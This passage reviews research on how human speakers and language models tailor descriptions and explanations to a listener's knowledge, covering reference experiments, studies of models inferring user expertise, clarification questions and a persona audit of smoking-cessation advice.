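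Matchers helped shape the descriptions by asking for more description on 36% of placements in the first round and 3% in the last. *Changing Ideas about Reference* (Clark and Bangerter, 2004) recounts an older experiment by Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer that shows how much this feedback matters. Speakers first called one figure "an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and eventually called it "the martini". Descriptions fell from an average of ten words to two when partners could reply with "uh-huh" or "which one?", but didn't get shorter when speakers talked into a tape recorder for a future listener.

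Pairs don't always settle on the shortest description that would work. In another experiment that Clark and Bangerter describe, people who had to distinguish one shoe from two others called it "the dress shoe". Most kept calling it that after the other two were gone, when "the shoe" would have been enough. They were less likely to keep the longer name with a new partner. Under Grice's rule, "dress" is unnecessary, but suddenly dropping it might make the old partner wonder whether something else had changed.

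### How much do speakers think about the listener?

Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience Design in Meaning and Reference*, argued that speakers design each utterance for specific listeners, and that listeners rely on this to work out what the utterance means. Hardly anyone disputes that speakers adjust to their listeners, but psychologists disagree about how much speakers think about the listener when they do.

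*What's in a Name?* (Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus, 2016) reviews the dispute over how speakers take account of what their listener knows. On one early account, people keep a mental diary of occasions when they, their listener and the thing in question were all present, and consult it when they choose their words. Many researchers thought this would take too much effort to be plausible. Some proposed instead that speakers use their own knowledge as a stand-in for the listener's and adjust for the difference only after something has gone wrong.

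There is good evidence that people's own knowledge biases their guesses about what others know. In a study by Susan Fussell and Robert Krauss, which Clark describes, students at Columbia University looked at pictures of fifteen public figures and estimated how recognizable each would be to other students. Their estimates correlated closely with the true figures (0.95). They rightly expected most students to recognize Woody Allen, whom 93% could name, and few to recognize the financier Carl Icahn, whom 7% could. But the students who could name General Alexander Haig, about half of them, thought he would be much more recognizable than the other half did. An expert with this bias would tend to explain too little to a beginner.

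The psychologists Wu and Keysar tested the self-centred account by teaching pairs of people overlapping sets of names. Each speaker learned some names with their partner and others alone. Speakers who had learned most of the names with their partner used more of the names that the partner couldn't know. Wu and Keysar concluded that speakers just estimate how much their knowledge overlaps with the listener's, instead of tracking which names the listener knows.

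When Heller and colleagues repeated the experiment, speakers almost always added a description to the names their partner didn't know, as in "the Dax, the spiky one" (an invented example). The description let the listener find the right item, and speakers had evidently realized that the name alone might fail. They didn't seem to be teaching the name for later use, because people used this form more often when Gorman and colleagues told them that each item would appear only once.

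The director who said "pointed at the top, Citicorp Center" did the same thing. This is practical when the speaker doesn't know who is listening, because a novice can follow it and an expert only has to hear a few extra words.

A further possibility is that ordinary memory does much of the work. If you learned a name alongside someone, talking to them again may bring it to mind without your having to think about what they know. Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus describe how Gorman and colleagues tested this by comparing three groups of speakers:

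- **Learned together.** These speakers had learned the shared names with their partner, and they were good at not using other names without a description.
- **Told only.** These speakers had learned alone, and the experimenters simply told them which names their partner had also learned. They did much worse, but still used a name on its own more readily if the partner knew it.
- **Learned with someone else.** These speakers then met a new partner who, they were told, knew the same names. They avoided unexplained names nearly as well as the first group, but added far more descriptions, even to names that the partner knew.

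Speakers can use a plain statement about what a listener knows, though less well than they use shared experience. When unsure, they tend to say more than the listener needs. A chatbot that reads one line about its user is in much the same position as a speaker who has only been told what the listener knows.

Gegg-Harrison and Tanenhaus also defend the self-centred speaker. People mostly talk to others who are fairly like them, especially in experiments that pair college students with each other. So your own knowledge is a sensible first guess about your partner's, provided you revise it as the conversation goes on.

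Some evidence suggests that people who have difficulty reasoning about other minds adjust their wording less to what a listener knows. *Adjustment of speaker's referential expressions to an addressee's likely knowledge* describes a tangram experiment in which patients with schizophrenia changed their wording less than healthy speakers did once their partner had encountered a figure. The gap was largest for patients who did badly on a standard test of reasoning about what others think. But the speakers were also becoming familiar with the figures, and that alone could explain a change from "a dancer" to "the dancer".

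So a description that suits its listener is weak evidence, even in people, that the speaker has reasoned about the listener's mind. But experimenters can rule out a simpler explanation and check whether the speaker still adjusts the description.

### The same task for three language models

Ryskin, Gawel and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Audience Design in LLMs*, adapted the New York experiment for GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5, which are now several generations old. They collected 80 photographs, two each of 20 landmarks in New York and 20 in San Francisco, and had each model describe each photograph three times for each kind of listener. The only information about the listener was a line at the start of the request describing the user as either living and working in the city, or living and working in "an isolated region outside the US" and never having been abroad.

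The request had three versions. The user asked for a description of the scene, for one they could remember and retell to other people, or for enough visual detail to draw the scene without seeing it. The table gives the average length of the descriptions and the share of their words that were proper nouns, such as "Rockefeller Plaza".

| Request and model | Words for a local | Words for a stranger | Proper nouns for a local | Proper nouns for a stranger |
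|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe, GPT-4o | 75.4 | 87.9 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Describe, GPT-4-turbo | 125.9 | 164.8 | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Describe, Gemini 1.5 | 51.2 | 63.7 | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Retell, GPT-4o | 94.3 | 109.8 | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Retell, GPT-4-turbo | 202.3 | 243.9 | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Retell, Gemini 1.5 | 60.9 | 79.1 | 5.1% | 1.1% |
| Draw, GPT-4o | 159 | 161 | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Draw, GPT-4-turbo | 284 | 295 | 2.5% | 1.5% |
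| Draw, Gemini 1.5 | 120 | 123 | 1.7% | 0.8% |

With the plain request, the stranger got about 12.5 more words than the local from GPT-4o (17%), 39 more from GPT-4-turbo (31%) and 12.6 more from Gemini (25%). Like the New Yorkers with their postcards, the models also used fewer names for the stranger. In the retelling version, GPT-4o used about four proper nouns per description for a local, but only one in every three descriptions for a stranger. A speaker who relied on their own knowledge would have named the landmarks for everyone.

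But the two introductions differ in more than knowledge of the city. The local's line names New York or San Francisco, so the model can infer where the photograph was probably taken and may be more confident about naming the landmark. The stranger's line names no city, and it suggests someone so cut off that they might need other things explained as well. In a fairer comparison, the stranger would have said that the picture was of New York and that they had never been there.

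When the user wanted to draw the scene, the difference in length disappeared for GPT-4o and Gemini. GPT-4-turbo still wrote 11 more words for the stranger, but its descriptions were nearly 300 words long. Ryskin and colleagues suggest that a request for exhaustive detail removes the pressure to be brief. Giving both listeners similar detail may also be the right response, since anyone drawing a building they can't see needs to know where the windows go, even if they live nearby.

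Even then, all three models used markedly fewer names when addressing the stranger. GPT-4o and Gemini changed what they said but not how much they said, so someone counting only words would have concluded that they were ignoring the listener.

Length depended much more on the model than on the listener. GPT-4-turbo wrote 126 words for a local, more than either of the other two models wrote for a stranger. All three models wrote more when asked to make the description easy to remember and retell, and GPT-4-turbo's descriptions for locals grew by 61%. Ryskin and colleagues included this request to bring in the limits of human memory, which would seem to call for fewer words.

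No one had to identify a landmark from these descriptions. The extra words for the stranger may have replaced a name the stranger wouldn't have recognized, or they may have been padding, and we can't tell which by counting words or proper nouns.

### When the user's messages stop getting shorter

Ryskin and colleagues then tested whether models shorten their descriptions over a conversation, as people do. They used only GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo, because Gemini couldn't do the task reliably. In each conversation, the user sent three images, one at a time. Each image showed the same five landmarks in a row, but in a different order, and the model had to describe the arrangement.

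At first the models seemed to behave like the tangram players. GPT-4o's second reply was about 40 words shorter than its first, and its third was about the same length as its second. GPT-4-turbo cut 68 words and then another 14. (The software for this part counts tokens, the words and pieces of words that models process, so these "words" aren't quite comparable with those in the table.)

But the user's messages also shrank, from 43 words to 25 to 16 in the New York version. A model that had learned to answer short messages briefly would produce the same pattern without keeping track of what the user had already seen. Ryskin and colleagues therefore wrote a version with messages of 43, 42 and 43 words, keeping the same thanks and friendly tone.

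Much of the shortening disappeared. GPT-4-turbo cut 34 words from its second reply, half as many as before, and made no further cut in its third. The GPT-4o figure is unreliable because the paper prints the same result, including the margins of error, for another experiment. In a separate comparison of the versions, GPT-4o's cut in the second reply was about 33 words smaller than the original 40, leaving a cut of about 7 words.

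The last pair of experiments used all sixteen landmarks in a four-by-four grid. With messages of constant length, GPT-4o's second reply was 34 words longer than its first, and its later replies stayed that long. GPT-4-turbo's second reply was about as long as its first, and its third was 30 words longer. The printed results for the version with shrinking messages repeat those of the five-picture experiment, so they can't be used. The comparison between the two versions still shows a reversal, since the change from the first reply to the second was 64 words higher when the messages didn't shrink (with a wide plausible range, 23 to 104).

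The listener's background still affected how much the models wrote. With constant messages, GPT-4o wrote 16 more words for the stranger in the five-picture task, and GPT-4-turbo wrote 30 more. In the sixteen-picture task, they wrote 29 and 46 more, respectively. So the models responded to a statement about what the user knew at the start, but much less to what the user had learned since.

A speaker who is penalized for each word, as in the RSA model, should drop what the listener already knows, however long the listener's last message was. These models didn't do so consistently, and with the larger grid they did the opposite. Ryskin and colleagues conclude that the shortening reflects patterns in the models' training rather than an inherent drive towards least effort.

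That seems right but incomplete, because the control changed more than the number of words. In the original version, the first message asked what each picture was and how they were arranged, the second asked only about the arrangement, and the third asked whether it was different from the last one, which needs little more than a yes. The control asked the model to "explain" how the arrangements compared. A request for an explanation invites a longer answer, however long the message is.

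A third version, in which the user gave curt commands, supports the same conclusion. GPT-4o's largest cut there, about 32 words, came in reply to the third message, which asked only whether the order had changed. On the present evidence, the models' brevity depended on how the user wrote, but it isn't clear whether the length of the message or the question in it mattered more. To find out, someone would have to pad the short questions with irrelevant words without changing the questions themselves.

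The speakers with the tape recorder showed that people don't shorten their descriptions automatically either. But those speakers got no feedback, while the users in both versions thanked the model and said "Got it". Ryskin and colleagues leave open whether people would also talk longer to a partner who kept sending long messages.

### A listener who has to act

VanderHoeven and colleagues test models in a Lego game where the listener's success can be measured. Models play both the directors, who each see one side of the hidden structure, and the builder, who follows one instruction per turn for 20 turns. In some games part of the structure is already built, so games start about 30% complete on average.

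The models do well at the game when they don't have to talk. A single builder that could see all three views finished 92% of the structure using GPT-4.1-mini and 93% using GPT-5.4-mini. When directors had to instruct the builder, the same models reached only 40% and 46%, even though everyone could see all three views. Sharing information was evidently a problem in itself, but the comparison exaggerates it, because the single builder also got a list of three correct moves at every step.

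The directors then went back to seeing one side each. The next table shows how many percentage points of the structure the teams added from that point, with GPT-4.1-mini as the builder. In some games the builder could use a tool that estimated how far each instruction would advance the structure. The builder also received either no guidance on interpretation, an order to take each message at face value, or a set of questions based on Grice's maxims to think through first.

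| Guidance for the builder | Tool | GPT-4.1-mini directors | GPT-5.4-mini directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| None | No | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| Take at face value | Yes | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| Take at face value | No | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| Gricean questions | Yes | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| Gricean questions | No | −0.1 | 4.7 |

With GPT-4.1-mini as the directors, the Gricean questions raised the gain from 5.8 points to 8.7, provided the builder also had the tool. This increase was barely statistically significant. With GPT-5.4-mini as the directors, the questions made no clear difference. VanderHoeven and colleagues infer that the newer model gives instructions that even a literal-minded listener can follow.

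They also found that when the director was Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, long messages tended to produce more failed moves and less accurate building by GPT-4.1-mini. GPT-5.4-mini was much less affected. Extra words in the Lego game were more of a problem for the weaker listener, which had to find the useful part. By contrast, in the worked example of the expert and the novice, the long answer was the safe choice for the weaker listener because its extra words explained something.

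However, VanderHoeven and colleagues use length as a stand-in for over-informativeness, and a long instruction may also be a muddled one. Their evidence on directors who had nothing left to contribute is more direct. If a director's side of the structure was already complete, any further instruction about it was superfluous, but directors sometimes gave one anyway. Builders who followed it were more likely to fail. (The study counts this as a breach of relevance, since Grice's maxims overlap here.)

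The researchers used pairs of instructions from earlier games to train Qwen to prefer one that the builder had acted on over one that it hadn't. The trained directors caused fewer failed moves and did about as well on these measures as GPT-5.4-mini. A small model can therefore learn to give more usable instructions if its training rewards those that the listener could use.

VanderHoeven and colleagues found that, among violations of the four maxims, false instructions did the most damage, followed by irrelevant instructions, those with the wrong amount of information, and ambiguous ones. This order is only a rough guide to how much harm each does, because they ranked the violations by statistical significance, which also depends on the number of examples of each.

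### Recognizing too little and too much

A model might say too much because it can't tell a superfluous detail from a useful one. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* tests this by checking which answer in each of its good and bad pairs a model assigns the higher probability, adjusted for length. Guessing would score 50%. Some of the bad answers give too little information, such as "A dish" in reply to a question about supper, and others add a superfluous detail, such as "which is a fruit" after a mention of watermelon.

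| Who answered | Says enough | Avoids the superfluous |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained on up to 10 million tokens (average) | 48% | 47% |
| Models trained on up to 100 million tokens (average) | 58% | 59% |
| OLMo-1B, trained on 3 trillion tokens | 76% | 83% |
| Children of about six or seven | 58% | 78% |

The smallest models did no better than chance on either half, and more training text improved both. OLMo-1B, which is still tiny by current standards, scored above the children, but there were only eight children, and they had the different task of pointing out the silly answer. The model was also better at avoiding superfluous information than at saying enough, so models do seem to have some sense of what is redundant. But the wrong answers in this test would be bad for any listener, so the scores don't show whether a model can recognize that a fact is redundant for one listener and new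 to another.

### From naming a building to explaining something

The New Yorker and the stranger both need to know which postcard to pick up, and "Citicorp Building" is a shorter way to tell someone who knows the name. The two answers about 0.1 + 0.2, however, contain different facts. A model could therefore choose perfectly between names and descriptions and still give the specialist a shortened version of the beginner's explanation.

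Knowledge of a landmark's name is also close to all or nothing, while knowledge of a subject has gaps in unpredictable places. Someone may understand binary storage but never have heard of rounding ties. So "I'm a programmer" is a much weaker clue to which explanation someone needs than "I live in New York" is to whether they will recognize Rockefeller Plaza. The experimenters also fixed what the listener wanted to do with each description, whereas someone asking for advice may want to make a decision, check one they have already made, or understand the reasons behind it.

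Mistakes are easier to notice in a picture game, too. If a description leaves out something the matcher needs, they ask or put down the wrong card, and the director can correct it. The patient whose list of things to avoid leaves out alcohol has no way of noticing the gap. The person who most needs the missing fact doesn't know enough to ask for it, so the assistant may never get the feedback that makes human descriptions both short and accurate.

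Finally, Ryskin and colleagues told their models explicitly where the user lived, whereas the people in the postcard experiment had to find out for themselves, usually within a couple of cards. Many users never state what they know, so an assistant has to infer it from how they write. A model that responds well to a stated background may not be able to do this.

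## Experiments on inferring what the user knows

The wording of a question is an unreliable clue to what the person asking knows. A beginner can paste "Why isn't 0.1 + 0.2 the double nearest to 0.3?" from a forum without knowing what a double is (a 64-bit float), while a specialist in a hurry may type "0.1+0.2 wrong??". A person's knowledge also varies from one question to the next. *Clarify User Expertise* (Cao and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a PhD student in computer science who is a novice in quantum mechanics. An assistant that remembered only the PhD would give answers about quantum mechanics that were too advanced for the student.

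### Judging from the question alone

Cao and Huang had GPT-4o judge how expert a user was from a single question. They took 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 academic subjects, and 50 from ARC-MCAS, which comes from school science tests in Massachusetts. The model judged each question five times, each time choosing one of five levels from novice to expert, or "unknown".

No real user had asked these questions, so there were no correct levels to compare the judgements with. Cao and Huang measured whether the model agreed with itself, using a statistic called Fleiss' kappa:

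κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The table gives it multiplied by 100, so that 100 is full agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

| Method | Agreement, MMLU-Pro | "Unknown", MMLU-Pro | Agreement, ARC-MCAS | "Unknown", ARC-MCAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 41 | 28% | 31 | 83% |
| Reasoning step by step | 28 | 26% | 70 | 90% |
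| Examples first (ExpertPrompting) | 36 | 26% | 72 | 94% |
| Majority vote over several samples | 85 | 32% | 75 | 87% |

An agreement of 72 is less meaningful than it seems because the model answered "unknown" 94% of the time. A model that always answered "unknown" would agree with itself perfectly without identifying what any user knows. Kappa partly corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that a very common answer would produce by chance. But only about 15 of the 250 judgements per test set were anything other than "unknown", so the score depends on the equivalent of three questions. The majority vote also raises agreement by hiding the disagreements within each vote.

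Cao and Huang reasonably conclude that models can't reliably judge a user's expertise from a question, but "unknown" is often the right answer, because anyone from a pupil to an examiner might type a school science question. The MMLU-Pro results are more worrying because, with direct prompting, the model named a level 72% of the time and often named a different one when it was given the same question again.

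### Asking first

Cao and Huang's solution, PASSING, questions the user before answering. It works in five steps:

1. The system drafts an answer and maps the concepts that a reader needs in order to follow it.
2. It chooses what to find out from a list of 13 strategies (such as checking whether the user can distinguish two similar concepts) and how to ask from a list of 8 (such as starting with a concrete situation).
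3. It uses the reply to fill in a form with five entries, including the extent of the user's knowledge and how easily detail overwhelms them.
4. It asks again until the form is full or it reaches a limit on the number of questions.
5. It assigns the user one of the five levels and writes the final answer to suit.

The system developed the strategies by practicing on simulated users, some of whom refused to answer, so that it would learn to ask questions without annoying people.

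In one example, a user asks why telescopes with large apertures can show fainter objects. PASSING asks whether they know what light-gathering power is, or how it differs from magnification. The user says they thought a bigger aperture was mainly for zooming in. PASSING then asks how they would collect more rainwater, and the user guesses that a wider opening catches more rain, and perhaps more light. PASSING rates them an advanced beginner and explains that doubling the aperture roughly quadruples the light collected.

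The two questions total 54 words and the final answer 45, so the user reads more before the answer than in it, and has to write replies as well. The answer also never mentions zooming, the one thing the user had said they misunderstood, though the rainwater question had steered them away from it. The user had told PASSING about a specific gap, but a label such as "advanced beginner" can't record what that gap is.

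PASSING asked an average of 1.2 questions. With simulated users, it chose the right level 77% to 87% of the time, depending on the model and the test set, compared with 16% to 22% for the competing methods. Cao and Huang describe the gain as nearly threefold, but the average rise they report, 288%, means that accuracy nearly quadrupled.

The other methods, however, had no evidence that could separate a novice from an expert who asked the same question, and a random guess would be right 20% of the time because the five levels were equally common. Asking the user was therefore almost bound to help. Yet the simulated users found the resulting answers only 4.1% more comprehensible, which suggests that either the system made little use of what it had learned or the simulated users weren't sensitive to the difference.

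The simulated users' levels were also unusually easy to identify. GPT-4o mini played the users, and each one knew every concept up to their level and none above it, whereas real people's knowledge has gaps. When ten graduate students in computer science and AI played the users instead, accuracy fell to between 56% and 77%. The students rated the comprehensibility of PASSING's answers at about 4.6 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for a competing method. But they were also acting, with a guide to how someone at each level would talk, and could only guess what a novice would find clear.

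PASSING's mistakes with experts are the most relevant to over-explaining. With GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro questions, PASSING correctly identified all 14 simulated novices but only 1 of the 14 experts, and rated the other 13 too low. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a newer model, it identified 10 of the 14 experts.

### Evidence from typing

People also unintentionally reveal something about their knowledge. *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026) combined the text of a question with a record of how the person typed it. Forty participants, mainly university students, used a chatbot for tasks in chemistry, computer science and business. They asked 1,270 questions and rated their expertise on each from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert).

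GPT-4.1 then estimated those ratings. For every word, it had the typing speed, the number of backspaces, and how long the person held each key and paused between keys. Park and colleagues expected people to type technical terms more steadily if they knew them well. The table gives the average error in levels.

| Evidence or method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Best competing method | 1.16 |
| Always guessing "novice" | 0.95 |
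| Typing only | 0.79 |
| Question only | 0.49 |
| Question and typing | 0.40 |

Park and colleagues report that their method cut the best competitor's error by 66%. They don't include the second row, but it follows from their data, because participants rated themselves novices on 651 of the questions. A program that ignored the user would therefore have beaten that competitor, and their method's error was 58% lower than the program's.

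The methods in the last three rows also had a big advantage, because before each judgement GPT-4.1 saw ten of the same person's other questions with the ratings they had given themselves. For the combined method, it was told to start from that person's usual level and normally move by no more than one step. Examples from other people gave worse results. So most of the accuracy seems to come from already knowing the user, and typing reduces the remaining error by about a fifth.

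Typing data did help with some misleading questions. One expert asked the chatbot to tell them everything about "priority scheduling and multilevel queue scheduling", two ways for a computer to decide which program runs next. From the text alone, the model took the broad request for a novice's. With the typing data, which showed that the person had typed the technical terms smoothly, it correctly chose "expert". But the method would be most useful when someone pastes a question full of jargon, and in that case there is no typing of the jargon to measure.

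Participants preferred answers written for their self-reported level of expertise, which scored 4.36 out of 5 for satisfaction, against 3.71 for ordinary answers. In a follow-up, 16 of them compared three answers to each of 522 earlier questions. Ordinary answers averaged 3.59, answers based on self-reported expertise 4.01, and answers based on the model's estimate of expertise 3.98. The estimate was therefore about as useful as the person's own rating, although satisfaction scores don't measure whether anyone learned more.

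Users could rate their own knowledge with one click, so why should an assistant record their typing? Park and colleagues warn that typing patterns can help identify people, and that the method may be unfair to people who have motor impairments or are using an unfamiliar keyboard. Tiredness also affects typing. The researchers suggest processing the data on the user's own device, which would help with privacy but wouldn't stop the system from mistaking a slow typist for a beginner.

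### When the first impression is wrong

A bad first guess does less harm if the assistant corrects it as the conversation goes on. Chatbots seem to keep track of who they are talking to. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues examined several models whose internal workings can be inspected, and found patterns of activity that correspond to unstated inferences about the user. However, a model can make such an inference without acting on it.

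In a small, informal set of experiments, one researcher gave chatbots a false description of the user in their system instructions. Another model played the user and sent messages that implicitly contradicted the description. Llama 3.3 70B mostly kept writing for the person described in the instructions. DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose written reasoning the researcher could read, was less consistent. In one conversation, it noted that a supposed child was describing a wife's maternity leave and a disagreement over investments, but still explained the finances in children's terms. DeepSeek adapted more readily when the instructions misstated the user's skill than when they misstated the user's age or command of English.

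DeepSeek completed only seven scenarios, once each, and the simulated users kept openly asking for simpler or more advanced material, which made it hard to test subtle cues. The conversation about investments is still informative because the problem there was the model's decision to follow its instructions even though it had noticed the mismatch. That decision may have been right, since a company that says its users are children might prefer to risk patronizing an adult than confusing a child.

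Instructing an assistant to check what the user understands may not lead to better explanations, even when the assistant has no false description to overcome. In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025) had people talk to Llama 3.1 70B for up to 15 minutes about the board game Quarto, black holes or the sleep cycle. Some people talked to a model instructed only to explain the topic, and others to one also instructed to find out what they didn't know and adjust its explanations.

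With the fuller instructions, the model tested people's knowledge more often. People sent more messages (9.3 on average, against 8.2), offered more explanations of their own, and rated the model more highly for involving them in the explanation. But across the 277 people in the analysis, scores on a comprehension test were almost identical, at 74.6% with the fuller instructions and 75.1% without. On questions about applying what they had learned, the scores were 69.5% and 67.0%, too close to count as a real difference.

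One reason may be that the model was better at checking than at adjusting. In 14 of the conversations with the fuller instructions, people signalled that they hadn't understood something. A readability formula rated the explanations that followed about 15% easier for sleep and 14% easier for black holes, but 38% harder for Quarto. These averages cover few conversations and vary widely, and they don't establish that the model explained what people had missed.

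People who explained more themselves tended to score higher on the test. Fichtel and colleagues suggest that explaining something helps people understand it, which fits earlier research. But people who already understood the topic would also have found it easier to explain.

### Guessing, asking and letting the user expand

An assistant that doesn't know who is asking can guess, ask, or give a short answer that the user can expand. The choice depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do. An experiment with human experts suggests that explaining too much does at least as much harm as explaining too little.

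Wittwer, Nückles and Renkl (2007), in *Is underestimation less detrimental than overestimation?*, paired 45 computer science students with 45 students of other subjects who had a moderate knowledge of computers. The students of other subjects asked their partners six set questions by text, such as what an FTP server is, and could ask as many follow-up questions as they liked. Each computer science student saw an on-screen rating of their partner's knowledge, which was accurate for some pairs and deliberately too high or too low for others. The table gives the average gain on an 18-point test and the total number of follow-up questions.

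| Rating on the expert's screen | Points gained | Follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 8.5 | 1.4 |
| Too high | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| Too low | 6.4 | 2.9 |

People learned about as little from experts who underestimated their knowledge as from experts who overestimated it. The explanations averaged 110 to 113 words in all three groups, so length can't account for the difference in learning. The groups' explanations differed in their mix of basic and advanced statements.

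The 65% threshold in the earlier worked example was based on the assumption that the long answer would only waste an expert's time. Wittwer and colleagues studied explanations in which basic material replaced advanced material, so the reader lost information. If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold drops to 50%. "When in doubt, write for the beginner" is therefore good advice only if the beginner's answer also contains the information the expert wanted, which was missing from the beginner's answer about 0.1 + 0.2.

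Assistants sometimes misjudge their users, as logs of Microsoft's Copilot show, so it may be worth asking. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the assistant estimates how much better it could do after hearing the user's reply and weighs that against the burden of the question. It may do better to act at once if it is already fairly certain or if the user can easily correct it afterwards. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) also considers people who supervise several tasks at once, since a question about one task uses up attention that they could give to another.

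The made-up numbers from the worked example illustrate this calculation. A question's value is the average utility it adds over the best guess, before subtracting the penalty for asking. For comparison, the penalty for the long answer was 0.8 higher than for the short one.

| Chance that the user is an expert | Best guess | Value of a question that always identifies the user | Value of one that is right 80% of the time |
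|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Long answer | 0.07 | 0 |
| 50% | Long answer | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| 65% | Almost a tie | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| 90% | Short answer | 0.14 | 0 |

A question is most useful when the assistant's two possible answers seem almost equally good. When the assistant is already 90% sure, a question whose reply is right 80% of the time is worthless, because neither reply would change which answer it should give. At even odds, the same question is worth 0.16, a fifth of the extra penalty for giving the long answer. That might justify asking "Do you know how computers store decimals?" but probably not PASSING's two questions about telescopes and rain.

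Asking users questions may also make them check the answer less carefully. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. The assistant first asked half of the people two questions about their preferences. Those people felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each answer, compared with 81 seconds for the others. Some answers broke a stated requirement, for instance by recommending a lock that would arrive after the deadline. People accepted 52% of these flawed answers unchanged if the assistant had asked questions, and 39% if it hadn't.

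They were also more likely to accept a flawed answer if the mistake was in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about (60%, against 43% for other parts). The questions were about preferences, and answers that followed those preferences may have been more persuasive for that reason alone. Zheng and colleagues didn't test questions about expertise, but those could plausibly have the same effect. A patient who has told an assistant that they know nothing about a medicine may trust it to have included everything a beginner needs.

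A short answer that the user can expand avoids the opening question and most of the harm from guessing wrong about an expert. But it relies on novices to ask for more. In the experiment by Wittwer and colleagues, people whose knowledge the experts had overestimated did ask, mostly about words and statements they hadn't understood, but they still learned less than people whose experts had an accurate rating of their knowledge. An expandable answer might do better, because clicking on a term takes less effort than writing a message, but Wittwer and colleagues didn't test that.

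Letting readers expand a short answer works best when they can tell what they don't know. Someone who doesn't know what a significand is will notice the unfamiliar word and can click on it, but the patient whose list left out alcohol can't tell that a warning is missing. An assistant can therefore leave the definition of a significand for the reader to expand, but it should put the warning about alcohol in the short answer, even if the reader is probably a pharmacist.

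## Persona audits: the same question from a novice and an expert

In a persona audit, users say who they are before they ask their question, so the model doesn't have to infer it. If assistants adapt what they say to the listener at all, they should be able to do it here.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of this kind on advice about quitting smoking. Official US guidance sets out which treatments work for adults, so the researchers could list the relevant facts in advance and count how many each user received.

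### Twelve smokers and four questions

The researchers wrote twelve self-descriptions, for people aged 16, 21, 40 and 68 at three levels of expertise (novice, informed and expert). The 40-year-old novice is an office manager with no medical background who has smoked a pack a day for 15 years. The 40-year-old expert is a lung specialist who knows the research on quitting but has secretly smoked for years.

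Every persona asked the same four questions: how to quit smoking, how to quit with gummies, how to quit with a necklace, and how to quit while pregnant. Gummies and necklaces aren't approved methods. (The design also means that a 68-year-old retired pharmacist asks about quitting while pregnant.)

The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. In April and May 2026, each model answered every combination of persona and question five times with no further instructions and five times with instructions meant to even out the answers. The six models gave 2,880 answers in total.

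A program searched each answer for seven kinds of fact and gave one point for each kind it found: nicotine replacement (such as patches and gum), prescription drugs, behavioural therapy, withdrawal symptoms, health risks, telephone quit-lines, and stopping abruptly ("cold turkey"). It also counted words and looked for phrases such as "talk to your doctor".

### Fewer facts for the experts

Without the extra instructions, five of the six models gave experts fewer facts than novices. The gap was widest for Claude Sonnet, which gave novices an average of 4.17 of the seven facts and experts 2.74. Claude Haiku gave novices 4.42 and experts 3.44. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok gave experts about half a fact less, and Gemini 2.5 Pro about a third of a fact less. GPT-5.5 gave experts slightly more facts than novices, 4.92 compared with 4.72.

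Judging by the overall averages, the two Claude models gave "informed" users, who had done a little background reading, about as many facts as novices. They gave fewer only when the user claimed to be an expert.

Measuring word counts instead of facts would have given a different picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote more for experts than for novices (1,151 words against 1,093) but gave them fewer facts. GPT-5.5 wrote 45% more for experts (562 words against 388) but added only a fifth of a fact on average. The Claude models had the widest gaps in facts, yet their answers averaged just under 200 words and varied little in length between personas. The similar lengths are also evidence against one innocent explanation for those gaps, that experts got the same facts in fewer, denser words.

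All six models referred novices to a doctor or another authority more often than experts. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 69% of its answers to novices and 26% of its answers to experts, Claude Haiku in 61% and 9%, and GPT-5.5 in 14% and 3%. Yousefi and colleagues describe this as sending people elsewhere instead of answering, but the program flags any answer that contains a referral phrase, even if it also answers the question. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers averaged over 1,100 words, so it was not simply sending people elsewhere. A novice also has to see a doctor to get a prescription drug, so a referral is more useful to them than to a pulmonologist.

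### Good tailoring, or missing facts?

The models may have been following Grice's maxim. The retired pharmacist mentions being very familiar with nicotine replacement and cessation drugs, so two of the seven facts are already common ground. A pulmonologist presumably knows all seven. For these readers, a higher score could simply mean that the answer included more that they already knew.

Yousefi and colleagues suggest another reading. A pulmonologist who smokes in secret may know that varenicline, one of the prescription drugs, exists, but may never have looked into taking it. The researchers also point out that people often hear they will get better answers if they share their background. If mentioning your expertise makes an assistant leave out what you asked about, following that advice gets you a worse answer.

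The details fit the first reading fairly well for Claude Sonnet. It named a prescription drug in 97% to 98% of its answers to each adult age group. With 60 answers per group, it left the drugs out at most twice per group, so each adult expert saw them in at least 18 of 20 answers. The facts that adult experts lost must therefore mostly have been others. The researchers' breakdown suggests they were health risks, which a lung specialist can do without, and quit-lines, which are less obviously dispensable because someone who knows a helpline exists may still not think of calling it.

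One of Sonnet's answers to the pulmonologist scored two out of seven. It named a prescription drug and discussed the shame that healthcare workers who smoke often feel, and how clinical knowledge doesn't protect them. The program gave no points for that discussion. It could be the most informative part of the answer for someone who already knows the research and has hidden their smoking for years, or it could be a platitude, and a count of seven basic facts can't show which.

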